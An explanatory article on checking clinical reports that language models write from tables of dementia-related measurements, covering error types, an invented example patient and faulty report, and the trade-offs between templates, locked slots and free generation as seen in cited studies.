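# Checking clinical reports that language models write from tables of measurements

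## What the table contains and what a faithful report must preserve

A language model is a program that continues text. It can turn a table of one patient's measurements, such as brain volumes and memory test scores, into a clinical report with several paragraphs of ordinary medical prose within seconds. The report usually reads well, but nobody can tell from the report alone whether it agrees with the table.

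The model receives the table as text. Software breaks the headings and numbers into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* (Treder, Lee and Tsvetanov, 2024) gives the example of "The dog bit the", where "cat" is a more likely continuation than "truck". The model does not look up values in the table at any step. It reports a test score correctly when that score, which appeared earlier in the text, is the most likely continuation. It produces the phrase "indicating mild impairment" by the same process, and the two look equally reliable in the report.

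### Who wants such reports

Memory clinics have an obvious use for reports written by language models. A specialist who assesses someone for Alzheimer's disease has to combine interviews, cognitive tests, scans and sometimes spinal fluid or genetic results in a written report. *AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points to staff shortages and long waits for this kind of assessment. It describes a system in which a language model calls specialised analysis tools and exports a written report for the patient's record. When five doctors worked through 100 cases with the system's help, their accuracy rose and the median time per case fell from 59 to 23 seconds. Working faster helps reduce waits, but 23 seconds is too short to compare a report with a table line by line.

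Measured volumes can help people read scans even without accompanying text. In *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia*, Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues (2021) gave nine raters a graphical sheet of brain volumes alongside the images. The raters detected 82% of the true cases of volume loss with the sheet, against 72% without it. They also felt more confident with the sheet, whether or not they were right. Readers may well place the same trust in a wrong number if the report looks official.

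Researchers have begun to use language models to write reports in other fields too. The stroke platform in *A clinical neuroimaging platform for rapid, automated lesion detection* uses Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to write the narrative that accompanies a lesion's measured volume and location.

Generated reports are also used as training data. A model that is to describe brain scans needs scans paired with reports, but the large dementia datasets mostly contain only scans and numbers. In *Leveraging Multimodal Models for Enhanced Neuroimaging Diagnostics in Alzheimer's Disease*, Chiumento and Liu (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write a report of 100 to 150 words for each of 468 patients in OASIS-4, a public dataset from a memory clinic population. They then used those reports as the correct answers for training another model. No clinician had validated the reports, which Chiumento and Liu list as a key limitation.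 Any errors in them become part of what the next model learns, though they don't mislead a doctor directly.

### An example patient

The running example is an invented woman, aged 74 at her first visit, who came back 24 months later.

| Measurement | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| MMSE (0–30) | 27 | 25 |
| CDR, global score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left hippocampus, volume | 3.10 mL | 2.95 mL |
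| Left hippocampus, z-score | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Right hippocampus, volume | 3.22 mL | 3.12 mL |
| Amyloid PET | not done | not done |

This is her source table, the structured record given to the model and the only permitted source of facts about her. Most of its rows hold repeated measurements, meaning the same quantity measured in one patient at several visits.

The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short test of orientation, attention, recall, language and a few other abilities. It has nineteen items and a top score of 30, and higher scores are better. Clinicians commonly take a score below 24 as a sign of a deficit, according to *The reliability of assigning individuals to cognitive states*, though age and education also affect the score. Other tests are scored in the opposite direction. A higher score on the ADAS13, which often appears in the next column of research tables, means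 worse cognition, according to the glossary in *Bayesian Event-Based Model for Disease Subtype and Stage Inference* (2025).

The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is based on an interview with the patient and someone who knows the patient well. Knight ADRC, the Alzheimer research centre at Washington University that trains people to use the rating, divides it into six areas: memory, orientation to time and place, problem solving, life outside the home, housework and hobbies, and personal care. The global score can be 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. Sources differ on what a score of 0.5 means. Knight ADRC's *CDR Scoring Table* calls it "very mild dementia", while UNC's *CDS QXQ* (2024), an instruction sheet for interviewers, calls it "questionable, or very mild dementia". In ADNI, a large research cohort that Hou and colleagues used, the average CDR was 0.45 among people with mild cognitive impairment, a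 diagnosis for decline that falls short of dementia. A report can safely give the number, but giving only a word means choosing among these interpretations.

The hippocampus is a structure deep in each temporal lobe that matters for memory, and Alzheimer's disease often damages it early. Software outlines it on an MRI scan and calculates its volume. One millilitre is 1,000 cubic millimetres, so 3.10 mL and 3,100 mm³ are the same measurement. The measured volume depends heavily on the software tool. Nobis, Manohar and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal volume across age*, applied two tools from the same software package to scans of 19,793 people in the UK Biobank study and got average volumes of 3.86 and 4.29 mL. That difference is nearly three times the volume that the example patient's left hippocampus lost in two years.

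Hippocampal volume also varies with head size, which is usually measured as intracranial volume, the space inside the skull. *Sex is a defining feature of neuroimaging phenotypes in major brain disorders* describes a meta-analysis in which raw hippocampal volumes were about 6 to 7% larger in men than in women, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for head or brain size. For this reason, some clinical software prints each volume as a percentage of intracranial volume and adds a percentile for age and sex, as in *Clinically feasible automated MRI volumetry of the brain as a prognostic marker*. A table can therefore list a volume, a percentage and a percentile for the same hippocampus, and a careless writer can swap them.

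A z-score is the distance of a value from a reference group's mean, in standard deviations of that group:

$$z = \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $v$ is the patient's volume, $\mu$ is the volume expected for someone like her, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. *LoV3D* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scales the volume for head size, then calculates $\mu$ from age and sex using only cognitively normal people. Suppose the example patient's expected left hippocampal volume is 3.52 mL, with a standard deviation of 0.35 mL. Her first z-score is then (3.10 − 3.52) / 0.35 = −1.2. Two years later, the expected volume is 3.51 mL and her z-score is (2.95 − 3.51) / 0.35 = −1.6. If the reference group's volumes follow a bell curve, she has gone from about the 12th percentile to just above the 5th.

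None of this means much without knowing the reference group. The UK Biobank curves for women in Nobis and colleagues stop at age 72, and the patient was two years older than that at her first visit. *Adapting UK Biobank imaging for use in a routine memory clinic setting* reports that a memory clinic in Oxford judged the UK Biobank data unsuitable as a reference because its patients were so much older than the people in that dataset.

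Amyloid PET is a scan that uses a radioactive tracer to show deposits of the protein amyloid, a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease. If the table records the scan as "not done", the report must keep that information and not present it as a negative result.

### A faulty report

Suppose the clinic requires the report to include every measurement from both visits and to list any test that nobody performed. A model might return this:

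> The patient is a 74-year-old woman with two visits 24 months apart. Her MMSE score fell from 27 to 25. At the first visit the left hippocampus measured 2.95 mL, showing marked atrophy. Amyloid PET was negative. These findings indicate early Alzheimer's disease.

It is a plausible paragraph, and a busy reader would probably accept it.

The table does contain a volume of 2.95 mL, but for the second visit. This is a **value error**, which means that a number, unit, date, side or test name differs from the table, or that a value is attached to the wrong unit, date, side or test name. The definition includes wrongly attached values because a search of the table for "2.95" would find the number and miss the error.

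"Marked atrophy" is a **reinterpretation**, a statement that starts from a real value but gives it a category, severity, certainty or cause that the table and the agreed rules do not supply. Published rules differ on this point. With the cut-offs that Jiang and colleagues chose, −1.2 counts as mild atrophy and −1.6 as severe. *Norms for Automatic Estimation of Hippocampal Atrophy* treats a hippocampus as abnormal only below the 5th percentile, a z-score of about −1.64, and by that rule neither visit qualifies. Even the word "atrophy" claims more than a single low volume can show, because it means that tissue has been lost. Nobis and colleagues point out that a person with a low percentile may have been born with a small hippocampus.

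The diagnosis is also a reinterpretation, because it gives a cause for the falling score and the small hippocampus. Nobis and colleagues list depression, schizophrenia, temporal lobe epilepsy and multiple sclerosis among the other conditions linked to hippocampal loss or small hippocampi. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, a test of heart-scan reports for patients, a real system made the same kind of leap when it inferred from an isolated conduction abnormality that the patient needed a pacemaker.

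The negative PET result is an **invented finding**, a statement about the patient with no basis in any cell of the table. Nobody scanned her, and a doctor who believes the sentence may decide that she doesn't need a scan. The result also fits badly with the diagnosis that follows it, so an alert reader might notice something wrong without seeing the table, but most inventions are harder to notice. Some come from the model's own instructions. When Llama 3.3 70B summarised interviews in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, a few summaries described symptoms as distressing and disruptive to daily life, which the patients had not reported. Those phrases were in the scoring guidance.

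Lastly, an **omission** is a required value or qualifier that the report leaves out. Here the paragraph omits the CDR for both visits, both z-scores, the right hippocampus, and the 3.10 mL that should appear in place of 2.95. These count as omissions only because the clinic required them, since every summary leaves something out. The unchanged CDR is the most serious omission because it is the only row that shows no worsening.

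Other research groups divide the errors in a similar way. The grader in *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a multi-agent system for neuroimaging in psychiatry, has instructions to penalise hallucinated patient facts, unsupported strong claims and reversed directions. *Retinal OCTA Phenotyping with LLM Reporting for Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), in which three models wrote reports from retinal measurements, scores agreement with the data separately from diagnostic caution. The split makes sense because a report can copy every number correctly and still make claims that the numbers don't support.

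### Claims and entailment

One sentence of the faulty report contains a misplaced volume and an unsupported severity, so a verdict on the whole sentence would be too coarse. The remedy is to split the text into atomic claims. An atomic claim is the smallest statement that can be judged true or false by itself. "At the first visit the left hippocampus measured 2.95 mL, showing marked atrophy" yields three:

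- The left hippocampus measured 2.95 mL at the first visit.
- The left hippocampus showed atrophy at the first visit.
- That atrophy was marked.

The table must entail each claim in the report, meaning that the claim must be true whenever the table is true. The table can entail "Her MMSE score was two points lower at the second visit" even if no cell contains a 2, because the difference follows from subtracting one score from the other. It does not entail "Her cognition declined", because a two-point drop can come from measurement error alone. *Measurement error of the Mini-Mental State Examination among individuals with dementia* cites an American study of people with Alzheimer's disease who took the test twice within a month, in which 95% of retest scores fell within six points of the first score.

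The statement "severe atrophy of the left hippocampus at the second visit" is a reinterpretation of the table unless the clinic has adopted the cut-offs of Jiang and colleagues and written them into the instructions. In that case, the statement follows from the table and the cut-offs together.

A claim can fail the test because the table contradicts it or because the table doesn't support it. The table contradicts a first-visit volume of 2.95 mL, but it contains nothing that would prove or disprove Alzheimer's disease. It also contradicts the PET claim, because "not done" rules out any result. Without that row, the claim would only be unsupported, which is harder to prove to a sceptical colleague. This is a good reason to keep the rows for missing tests in the table.

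### Faithful reports and true ones

A report is faithful if it agrees with its source table, whether or not the table is correct. Tables are wrong fairly often. *Norms for Automatic Estimation of Hippocampal Atrophy* started from 545 healthy people and discarded every scan on which the software had outlined the hippocampus badly. This excluded 13 people for one program and 124 for the other. If a volume from one of those failed outlines had gone into a patient's table, a faithful report would have repeated it, and only someone who looked at the scan could have caught the error.

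A sentence can also be true but unfaithful. The example patient may have early Alzheimer's disease, and a scan next year might show it. The sentence in her report would still be unfaithful, because the table doesn't support it and the model would have been just as likely to write it about a patient for whom it was false.

The common word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. Treder and colleagues' glossary uses it for incorrect or irrelevant output "not supported by the input data or real-world facts", which combines two standards, although a statement can meet one and fail the other. Comparing a report with the table can only enforce the first standard, support by the input data. That standard applies only to statements about the patient. A remark that the hippocampus matters for memory is general knowledge, and a clinic can choose whether to allow it.

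### Why fluent text goes beyond its data

Real radiology reports contain more than measurements. Jiang and colleagues describe a report that combines observations from the image, clinical context from cognitive tests, a comparison with the previous scan and a final impression that draws these together. A neuroradiologist can write that impression because they have looked at the scan. A model trained on many such reports has learned that an interpretation follows the numbers. After writing "2.95 mL", it is likely to continue with a phrase like "consistent with atrophy", whether or not anything in the table supports it.

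Synthetic training data can strengthen the habit. Chiumento and Liu used fixed ranges to convert the scores and volumes into words before GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports. The reference report they print contains no numbers. It describes "severe atrophy" of both hippocampi and ends with findings that support Alzheimer's disease, "confirming" the decline. Their table had a column for the final diagnosis, so naming the disease was faithful in that case. But a model trained on such reports learns to end with a diagnosis, and it will later be given tables like the example patient's, which have no diagnosis column. *Data-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) avoided free writing by putting each volume into a fixed sentence, which makes the text dull but leaves no room for an impression.

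The invented PET result probably has a similar cause. Doctors mention an amyloid scan mostly when there is a result to discuss, so in the text that models learn from, the words "amyloid PET" tend to come just before "positive" or "negative". This is an inference from how training works, and none of these studies tested it directly. If it is right, the rows marked "not done" are among those where a model is most likely to invent a result.

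## Preparing the table and choosing which text the model writes

Before a language model writes anything, a clinic chooses what the model will read and how much of the report it will write. These choices determine which errors can happen.

### From a database export to a source table

The example patient's table was easy to read because its rows had plain names and units. A raw export from a hospital database would look more like this invented one:

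| Field | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| VISDATE | 04/03/24 | 04/03/26 |
| MMSE_TOT | 27 | 25 |
| CDGLOBAL | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HIPP_L | 3100 | 2950 |
| HIPP_L_Z | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| HIPP_R | 3220 | 3120 |
| AMYPET | −4 | −4 |

A model would probably guess most of this correctly, but a reader of the finished report couldn't tell a wrong guess from a right one. The first date could mean 4 March or 3 April. The volumes have no unit. In this database −4 means "not done", but a model without the codebook could read it as a measurement, or take the minus sign to mean a negative scan.

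A script should first look up each code in the database's codebook, write out its full name, and stop if a code isn't listed. Vu and Balloccu (2026), in *Prompts Without Evidence*, similarly replaced each coded value in OASIS-3, a large dataset on ageing and dementia, with its clinical description. They cite earlier work in which models understood tables better when the tables were written out as descriptive text.

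Next, each number needs its own unit, side and date. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) turned the records of children with suspected appendicitis into short notes. One sample note gives a girl "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", which is a thousand times too low because laboratories report white cells in thousands per microlitre. The paper prints only part of the template behind the note, so the error could have come from the template or from the model that reworded the text. It is safest to keep each number and its unit in the same cell and to convert units in code, so that 3100 mm³ becomes 3.10 mL before the model receives it.

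Giving every value its own row should also help. The model reads the table as a string of tokens, and in a wide table the heading "second visit" is far from 2.95. With the visit and the value side by side, the model is less likely to attach the volume to the wrong visit, as happened in the faulty report. This is an inference from how models read text, and none of the studies in this section measured the benefit.

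#### Missing values

A model may fill an empty cell with a guess. In one of the notes that Bateni and Abdolali audited, a missing value had become a zero. The remedy is to state in words that the value is missing. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave their model stock sentences for empty records, such as "No surgical records available." They also had it label laboratory cultures as completed or pending. That distinction is worth copying, because "not done", "result pending" and "scan failed" call for different actions from the doctor.

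Chiumento and Liu avoided the problem in their synthetic reports from OASIS-4 by keeping only people with complete data from within a year of the scan. This excluded 195 of the 663 people in the dataset, and a clinic can't exclude its patients in the same way.

Telling the model about data that the table doesn't contain is also unwise. Vu and Balloccu asked 12 openly available models to classify people from tables of clinical data, as depressed or healthy in one dataset and as cognitively declining or normal in OASIS-3. In one condition, they added a phrase about the patient's MRI data to the instructions but supplied no such data. The F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, rose from 0.15 to 0.73 on depression and from 0.26 to 0.59 on OASIS-3, whereas a remark about the weather did not raise it. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

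The improvement had little to do with the patients, since the model also became more likely to label healthy people as depressed. Larger models changed much less on depression, and several that had done well on OASIS-3 got worse. A psychologist who rated 48 of the small model's explanations found unverified clinical details in them, with and without the MRI material. The task was classification, not report writing, but the same practical advice applies to reports. A table with no PET result should not have a heading such as "MRI and PET results". A row that reads "Amyloid PET: not done" is different, because the same line shows that there is no result.

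#### Context and arithmetic

The table should name the reference group for each z-score. *An Explainable Diagnostic Framework for Neurodegenerative Dementias via Reinforcement-Optimized LLM Reasoning* (Zamai, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) compared brain volumes with curves from 2,944 scans of healthy people aged nine months to 94 years. Unlike the UK Biobank curves, these cover the example patient's age. The table should also name the software that measured the volumes and give the direction of each test.

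Finally, ordinary code should compute every value derived from others, including z-scores, differences, percentages and the time between visits. Language models can subtract, but code does it the same way every time. The code should use unrounded values. Volumes of 3.149 and 2.951 mL differ by 0.2 mL, but subtracting the rounded values, 3.1 and 3.0, gives 0.1.

The code should also not calculate a value when any of its inputs is missing. Bateni and Abdolali compute two standard appendicitis scores from symptoms and blood tests, but only if every component is available. By the same rule, if the example patient's second MRI had failed, the table would list the change in volume as "not calculated".

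After all this, her table looks as follows.

| Row | Measurement | Visit | Value | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) | First, 4 March 2024 | 27 out of 30 | Higher is better |
| 2 | Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) | Second, 4 March 2026 | 25 out of 30 | Higher is better |
| 3 | Change in MMSE | First to second, 24 months | −2 points | Row 2 minus row 1 |
| 4 | Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), global score | First, 4 March 2024 | 0.5 | Scale 0 to 3, higher is worse |
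| 5 | Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), global score | Second, 4 March 2026 | 0.5 | Scale 0 to 3, higher is worse |
| 6 | Change in CDR | First to second, 24 months | 0 | Row 5 minus row 4 |
| 7 | Left hippocampus, volume | First, 4 March 2024 | 3.10 mL | Software A, version 2 |
| 8 | Left hippocampus, volume | Second, 4 March 2026 | 2.95 mL | Software A, version 2 |
| 9 | Change in left hippocampal volume | First to second, 24 months | −0.15 mL (−4.8%) | Row 8 minus row 7 |
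| 10 | Left hippocampus, z-score | First, 4 March 2024 | −1.2 | Reference: cognitively normal women of her age and head size |
| 11 | Left hippocampus, z-score | Second, 4 March 2026 | −1.6 | Reference: cognitively normal women of her age and head size |
| 12 | Right hippocampus, volume | First, 4 March 2024 | 3.22 mL | Software A, version 2 |
| 13 | Right hippocampus, volume | Second, 4 March 2026 | 3.12 mL | Software A, version 2 |
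| 14 | Change in right hippocampal volume | First to second, 24 months | −0.10 mL (−3.1%) | Row 13 minus row 12 |
| 15 | Right hippocampus, z-score | Both visits | Not calculated | |
| 16 | Amyloid PET | Both visits | Not done | No result exists |

The table is longer than the export, but it leaves much less to guess. Row 15 is there because a model given a z-score for only one side might use it for both. The row numbers let a reviewer trace any sentence back to its source.

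### What each design lets the model change

Once the table is ready, the clinic can choose how much of the report the model writes. There are four main designs.

| Design | What the model can change | What can still go wrong | How it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Nothing | The same template mistake in every report | Stiff, always in the same order |
| Template reworded by a model | Every word and number | Dropped or reversed facts, altered units, added phrases | Natural |
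| Model prose around locked number slots | The words between the values | A value in the wrong sentence, unsupported interpretation, omissions | Mostly natural |
| Free generation from the table | Selection, order, words and numbers | Any of the errors in the faulty report | Natural, and adapts to the patient |

### Fixed templates

A fixed template is a set of sentences with gaps that code fills with values, so no model can miscopy a digit at this step. *Data-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* uses a very plain template. The printed example includes "Hippocampal volume: 7323.00 mm³, Ventricular size: 43767.00 mm³" and lists four more brain regions in the same way.

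The example also shows what a template can't prevent. It doesn't specify a side for the hippocampus, and the volume is so large that it is presumably the sum of both sides. The two zeros after the decimal point suggest a precision that no scan has. The text opens with "A photo of NC", where NC is the diagnostic label for a normal control. That made sense for training a model to match scans with diagnoses, but in a clinic it would put the conclusion before the evidence. But a template mistake appears in every report, so someone is likely to notice it, and one edit removes it everywhere.

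Templates can be more sophisticated than this. Zamai and colleagues use software to outline more than 132 brain structures, then convert each structure's volume into a z-score and translate that into one of seven grades, from severe atrophy to severe enlargement. Code then assembles the report by grouping the findings into cortex, deeper structures and ventricles, sorting each group by severity, and mentioning differences between left and right. With so many structures, the sorting probably improves readability more than elegant sentences would.

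The framework also uses alternative sentence templates to produce several differently worded reports from each scan. This removes some of the stiff repetition that people usually complain about in templates, without using a language model. The framework uses a language model only afterwards, to read the report and propose a diagnosis.

Replacing the numbers with grades apparently loses little information for diagnosis. A conventional classifier using the numerical scores reached 62.9 on macro-F1, an average over the five diagnostic groups with a maximum of 100. The best fine-tuned language model reached 65.1 from the worded reports alone. A clinician comparing two visits would still want the numbers, because a volume can fall noticeably and stay within one grade.

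For the example patient, a template with a few simple branches is enough:

> At the first visit, on 4 March 2024, the left hippocampus measured 3.10 mL (z-score −1.2). At the second visit, on 4 March 2026, it measured 2.95 mL (z-score −1.6). The CDR global score was 0.5 at both visits. Amyloid PET was not done.

The code chooses between "was 0.5 at both visits" and "rose from 0.5 to 1" by comparing two cells. Each branch is easy to test, but the main drawback of the design is that the number of branches to maintain grows with every new measurement and every way it can be missing.

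### Templates reworded by a model

Bateni and Abdolali used a template for accuracy, had a model smooth the prose, and counted the resulting errors. They needed realistic notes to test a diagnostic system, but had only tables from two German hospitals. Their code put each child's values into a fixed first-person text. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, then rewrote the text. They instructed it to preserve every clinical fact, add none, and offer no diagnosis or commentary.

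The researchers checked a sample of the rewritten notes against the original tables, covering about 20 features per note for the first hospital and 17 for the second.

| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Notes audited | 31 | 10 |
| Features checked, approximately | 620 | 170 |
| Errors | 21 (3.4%) | 5 (2.9%) |
| Omissions | 10 | 3 |
| Contradictions | 7 | 1 |
| Values replaced by a vaguer description | 3 | 1 |
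| Missing value written as zero | 1 | 0 |
| Notes with at least one error | 17 | 3 |

Bateni and Abdolali conclude that the notes preserve more than 96% of the audited information, which is good enough for their purpose. A clinic would look at the last row, where more than half of the Regensburg notes contained an error, although only about one feature in thirty was wrong. The more values a patient's report contains, the more likely it is to include at least one error, even when the error rate per value is low.

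The audit probably missed some errors too. It looked for features from the table, so it would not necessarily count a phrase the model had added. In the sample note with the white-cell error, the appendix also "showed signs of being inflamed". The ultrasound variables in the system's schema cover whether the examination took place, its number, the appendix and its diameter, and free fluid. None of them records inflammation, so the model probably added the phrase itself, despite the ban on diagnoses.

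The template may be partly to blame. It contains lines such as "I experienced nausea:" followed by the value from the table. If the value is "no", only that last word makes the line a denial, so a small model that drops it contradicts the table. It would be better for code to choose between "I felt sick" and "I did not feel sick", which would also leave less need for the model to reword the line.

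A stronger model would very likely make fewer mistakes than Llama-3.1-8B, the only model the audit covered. But with any model, the design has a weakness, because it lets the model rewrite the whole text, including the numbers, after the code has already produced a correct version.

### Prose around locked slots

The obvious repair is to take the numbers away from the model. It writes sentences with named gaps, and code fills the gaps from the source table afterwards:

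> Her MMSE score was {MMSE_FIRST} at the first visit and {MMSE_SECOND} at the second.

The model can arrange and phrase these sentences freely, but it never types a 27 or a 25. The code can reject a draft that contains an unknown slot, lacks a required one, or has a digit outside a slot. Numbers written as words, such as "two points lower", need a separate rule.

The slots guarantee little more than that the digits match the table. If the model writes "At the first visit the left hippocampus measured {HIPP_LEFT_SECOND}", the code will print the second visit's 2.95 mL and reproduce the value error from the faulty report. The model can also write anything around the slot, including an unsupported "marked atrophy" after a correct volume.

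Larger slots make misplaced values less likely. A slot that expands to "3.10 mL at the first visit (4 March 2024)" includes the unit and date, and if a slot expands to a whole sentence, the model can't misplace the value within it. With whole-sentence slots, however, the design is a template again, and the model only chooses the order and writes the transitions.

Another choice is whether to let the model see the values. If it can't, it has little material for an interpretation, but it also can't determine whether to write "rose" or "fell", so the code would have to supply that word too. If the model can see the values, its prose will fit the data better, but it is again more likely to try to explain the data. None of the systems described in this section uses locked slots, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than a measured error rate.

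### Free generation from the table

In the fourth design, the model receives the table and instructions and writes the whole text. The OASIS-4 reports of Chiumento and Liu are an early example from 2024, but most of their methods should now be avoided. They turned the measurements into categories first, and they set GPT-4o-mini's temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next token, to 0.7. They chose this value to imitate real clinical writing, but such variation isn't useful when the next token is a test score.

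Later systems gave the model more structured input and stricter instructions. In *From segmentation to explanation* (Valerio, Trufanova and colleagues, 2025), software outlines brain tumours or multiple sclerosis lesions and maps them onto an atlas of brain regions. The model receives the result as JSON, a text format that labels every value, and the prompt restricts the model to those data. The researchers tried the design with three families of open models, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They assessed the reports for varied vocabulary, readability, coherence and coverage of the information, but a report can do well on all four and still contain a false statement.

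An example of the system's output appears in *BTReport* (2026), where Heras Rivera and Chen compared the system with their own. The output states that 40.03% of the tumour lies in one region, which is more precise than anyone needs. It also lists the colours that mark each part of the tumour, presumably because they were in the input. Despite the labelled data and strict prompt, the model explained what the measurement meant, writing that contrast enhancement suggests "a highly vascularized and active part of the tumor".

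#### BTReport

Heras Rivera and Chen go further in separating measurement from writing. Their software first fits a standard brain atlas to the patient's scan to outline normal structures, even where a tumour has distorted them. It then measures the tumour and the swelling around it, counts the lesions, and calculates the midline shift, which is how far the centre of the brain has moved sideways. Another program fills in a standard checklist of tumour features. A language model receives the data only after these steps, along with findings sections from real reports as examples of style. The researchers ran two open models on local machines, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

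The system was tested on 129 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, whose scans came with a radiologist's report. The table below compares generated reports with the radiologists' reports. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share. Precision is roughly the share of claims in the generated report that the radiologist's report supports, and recall is the share of the radiologist's claims that the generated report contains. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, made those judgements.

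| System | ROUGE-1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTReport with gpt-oss, newer tumour outlines | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.349 |
| BTReport with gpt-oss, older tumour outlines | 0.360 | 0.345 | 0.325 |
| BTReport with Llama, older tumour outlines | 0.362 | 0.377 | 0.274 |
| AutoRG-Brain, a model fine-tuned on scans and reports | 0.268 | 0.282 | 0.186 |
| System of Valerio and colleagues | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.147 |

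BTReport scores clearly highest, though its prompt contained examples in the target hospital's style, which must have increased the number of words it shared with the radiologist's reports. Its precision of 0.41 means that the radiologist's reports supported 41% of its claims, but the other 59% weren't necessarily false. For example, BTReport states what percentage of the tumour takes up contrast, and this claim counts as unsupported if the radiologist leaves it out. The top two rows use the same model and prompt and differ only in the software that outlines the tumour, so a better table alone made the reports agree more with the radiologist's.

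BTReport's values for midline shift differed from the radiologist's by 1.2 to 1.3 mm on average, and its values for tumour volume by 1.8 to 2.0 cm³. Its lesion count was off by 1.5 with the older outlines and by 0.4 with the newer ones. It reported the correct side of the tumour in every case, but agreed with the radiologist about whether the ventricles (the brain's fluid spaces) were flattened in only 52 to 56% of cases.

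All of these figures measure how far the models' text differed from the radiologist's findings. Heras Rivera and Chen don't report how often the text departed from the measurements the model had received, so we can't tell from the study how faithful the writing was. In one printed case, the radiologist measured a shift of 14 mm and both models wrote 12 mm. Because the models agree, they probably copied the software's value correctly, and the difference from the radiologist's value arose before they wrote anything.

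The printed reports contain some departures in wording. Llama gives the volume of swelling as 83.6 mL and gpt-oss gives it as 84 mL. Either is acceptable to a reader, but rounding by the model makes it harder to extract the values later and compare them with the table. It would be simpler to round in code and forbid the model to round again.

A sentence about the ventricles is more worrying. The prompt lists asymmetrical ventricles and tumour growth into the ventricle lining as separate items, while the gpt-oss report describes the right ventricle as compressed "secondary to" that growth. Both facts may be correct, but the model appears to have added the causal link, which makes the sentence a reinterpretation.

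Another generated report ends with "the basal cisterns remain patent", meaning that certain fluid spaces at the base of the brain are open. This looks like an invented finding, because Heras Rivera and Chen list the state of these cisterns among the features they still plan to add. The instructions banned structures absent from the data, but the remark probably came from the style examples, which showed how such reports usually end. When the researchers sorted the claims in real reports by topic, open cisterns were among the most common.

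That sorting exercise is a good idea for any clinic. It showed that 21 of BTReport's 22 measured features were common topics in real reports, so the table held the right measurements. It also identified common topics that the table didn't cover, such as bleeding and restricted diffusion (a pattern seen on a type of scan that the system doesn't use). A model is most likely to invent findings on these topics. The prompt forbids any mention of diffusion, and a similar ban on cisterns would have taken one line.

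Prompts can cause errors as well as prevent them. BTReport's full prompt requires the model to describe a midline shift below 5 mm as no shift while still giving the measurement. The rule is explicit, but "no midline shift, 4 mm" may confuse a reader. One sample report instead describes a 4 mm shift as "minimal". Either that report came from BTReport's shorter prompt, which lacks the rule, or the model did not follow the instruction.

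### The average temperature in Taiwan

Three hospitals of Taipei Medical University found in routine work that instructions to a language model have limits. In October 2024, they began using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft the handover notes that nurses write for the next shift. For each section of the note, the system fetches the relevant records and sends them to the model with a separate prompt. A nurse then corrects and confirms the draft.

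For vital signs, Chen and colleagues prompted the model to extract temperature, pulse, blood pressure and a few other values from the past eight hours and list them in order. This is copying, one of the easiest tasks for a model. But during development and testing, they found that it sometimes added an average body temperature that nobody had recorded.

They don't mention whether the averages were arithmetically correct, but this hardly matters, because a correct average can still mislead the next nurse. Readings of 36.8, 39.1 and 36.9 °C average 37.6 °C, which makes a spike of fever look like a slightly raised temperature. That average would pass a strict test of entailment because it follows from the recorded values.

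The team rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and inferences, and required nurses to review every note, but considered the remaining risk clinically unacceptable. The hospitals stopped using the model for vital signs and went back to displaying the recorded values directly. They kept it for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

The model also kept writing the laboratory section, where it compares each result with its reference range and marks it as high or low. Chen and colleagues describe no change there, which is surprising because comparing two numbers in code is even easier than listing temperatures.

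The drafts did save time. The average time nurses needed per patient, which varied by hospital and shift, fell from 3.5 to 4.3 minutes in September 2024 to 1.2 to 2.5 minutes in the following three months. Nurses edited 51% to 86% of the drafts before confirming them. The logs don't record whether an edit corrected a false statement or only changed the style, so the share of edited drafts doesn't show how many were wrong.

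### Choosing a design

The Taiwanese hospitals ended up with different designs for different parts of one document, and this is probably the right approach for most clinics. The design for each part should depend on the form of its source. A radiology report is already prose, and no template can summarise it. A temperature chart or a list of brain volumes has a fixed structure, so a model that rewrites it can add little of use and may introduce errors.

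The example patient's table is entirely of the second kind. Her report could print the measurements as a table, follow them with template sentences, and contain no model-written text. It would be dull, but a doctor who sees many of these reports may prefer to find the same value in the same place every time. None of the studies here had clinicians choose between a template and a model's prose written from the same table, so the value of the better prose is unproven.

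The case for using a model is stronger when the tables vary more. A memory clinic whose patients have had between two and forty tests would need very many templates to produce readable summaries. Locked slots seem the best compromise there, with required slots for the values that must appear and whole template sentences for the riskiest rows, such as missing tests. Free generation is hard to justify for measurements, even with a good prompt. BTReport's reports are fluent and mostly sensible, but someone still has to check them for problems like the sentence about the cisterns.

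## Checking that each value is reproduced exactly

Every number in a report should match a cell in the source table, so a program can check the numbers without medical knowledge. The hard part is matching each number to the right cell, and models that copy numbers also have trouble choosing the right cell.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) had six open models extract results from the tables of ten research papers. Excluding one dataset with unit problems, only 30 of 16,298 comparisons between two models' outputs differed by more than rounding. Those differences came from mixed-up settings, method variants, rows or columns. The study compared the models only with each other, so it would have missed any error they all shared.

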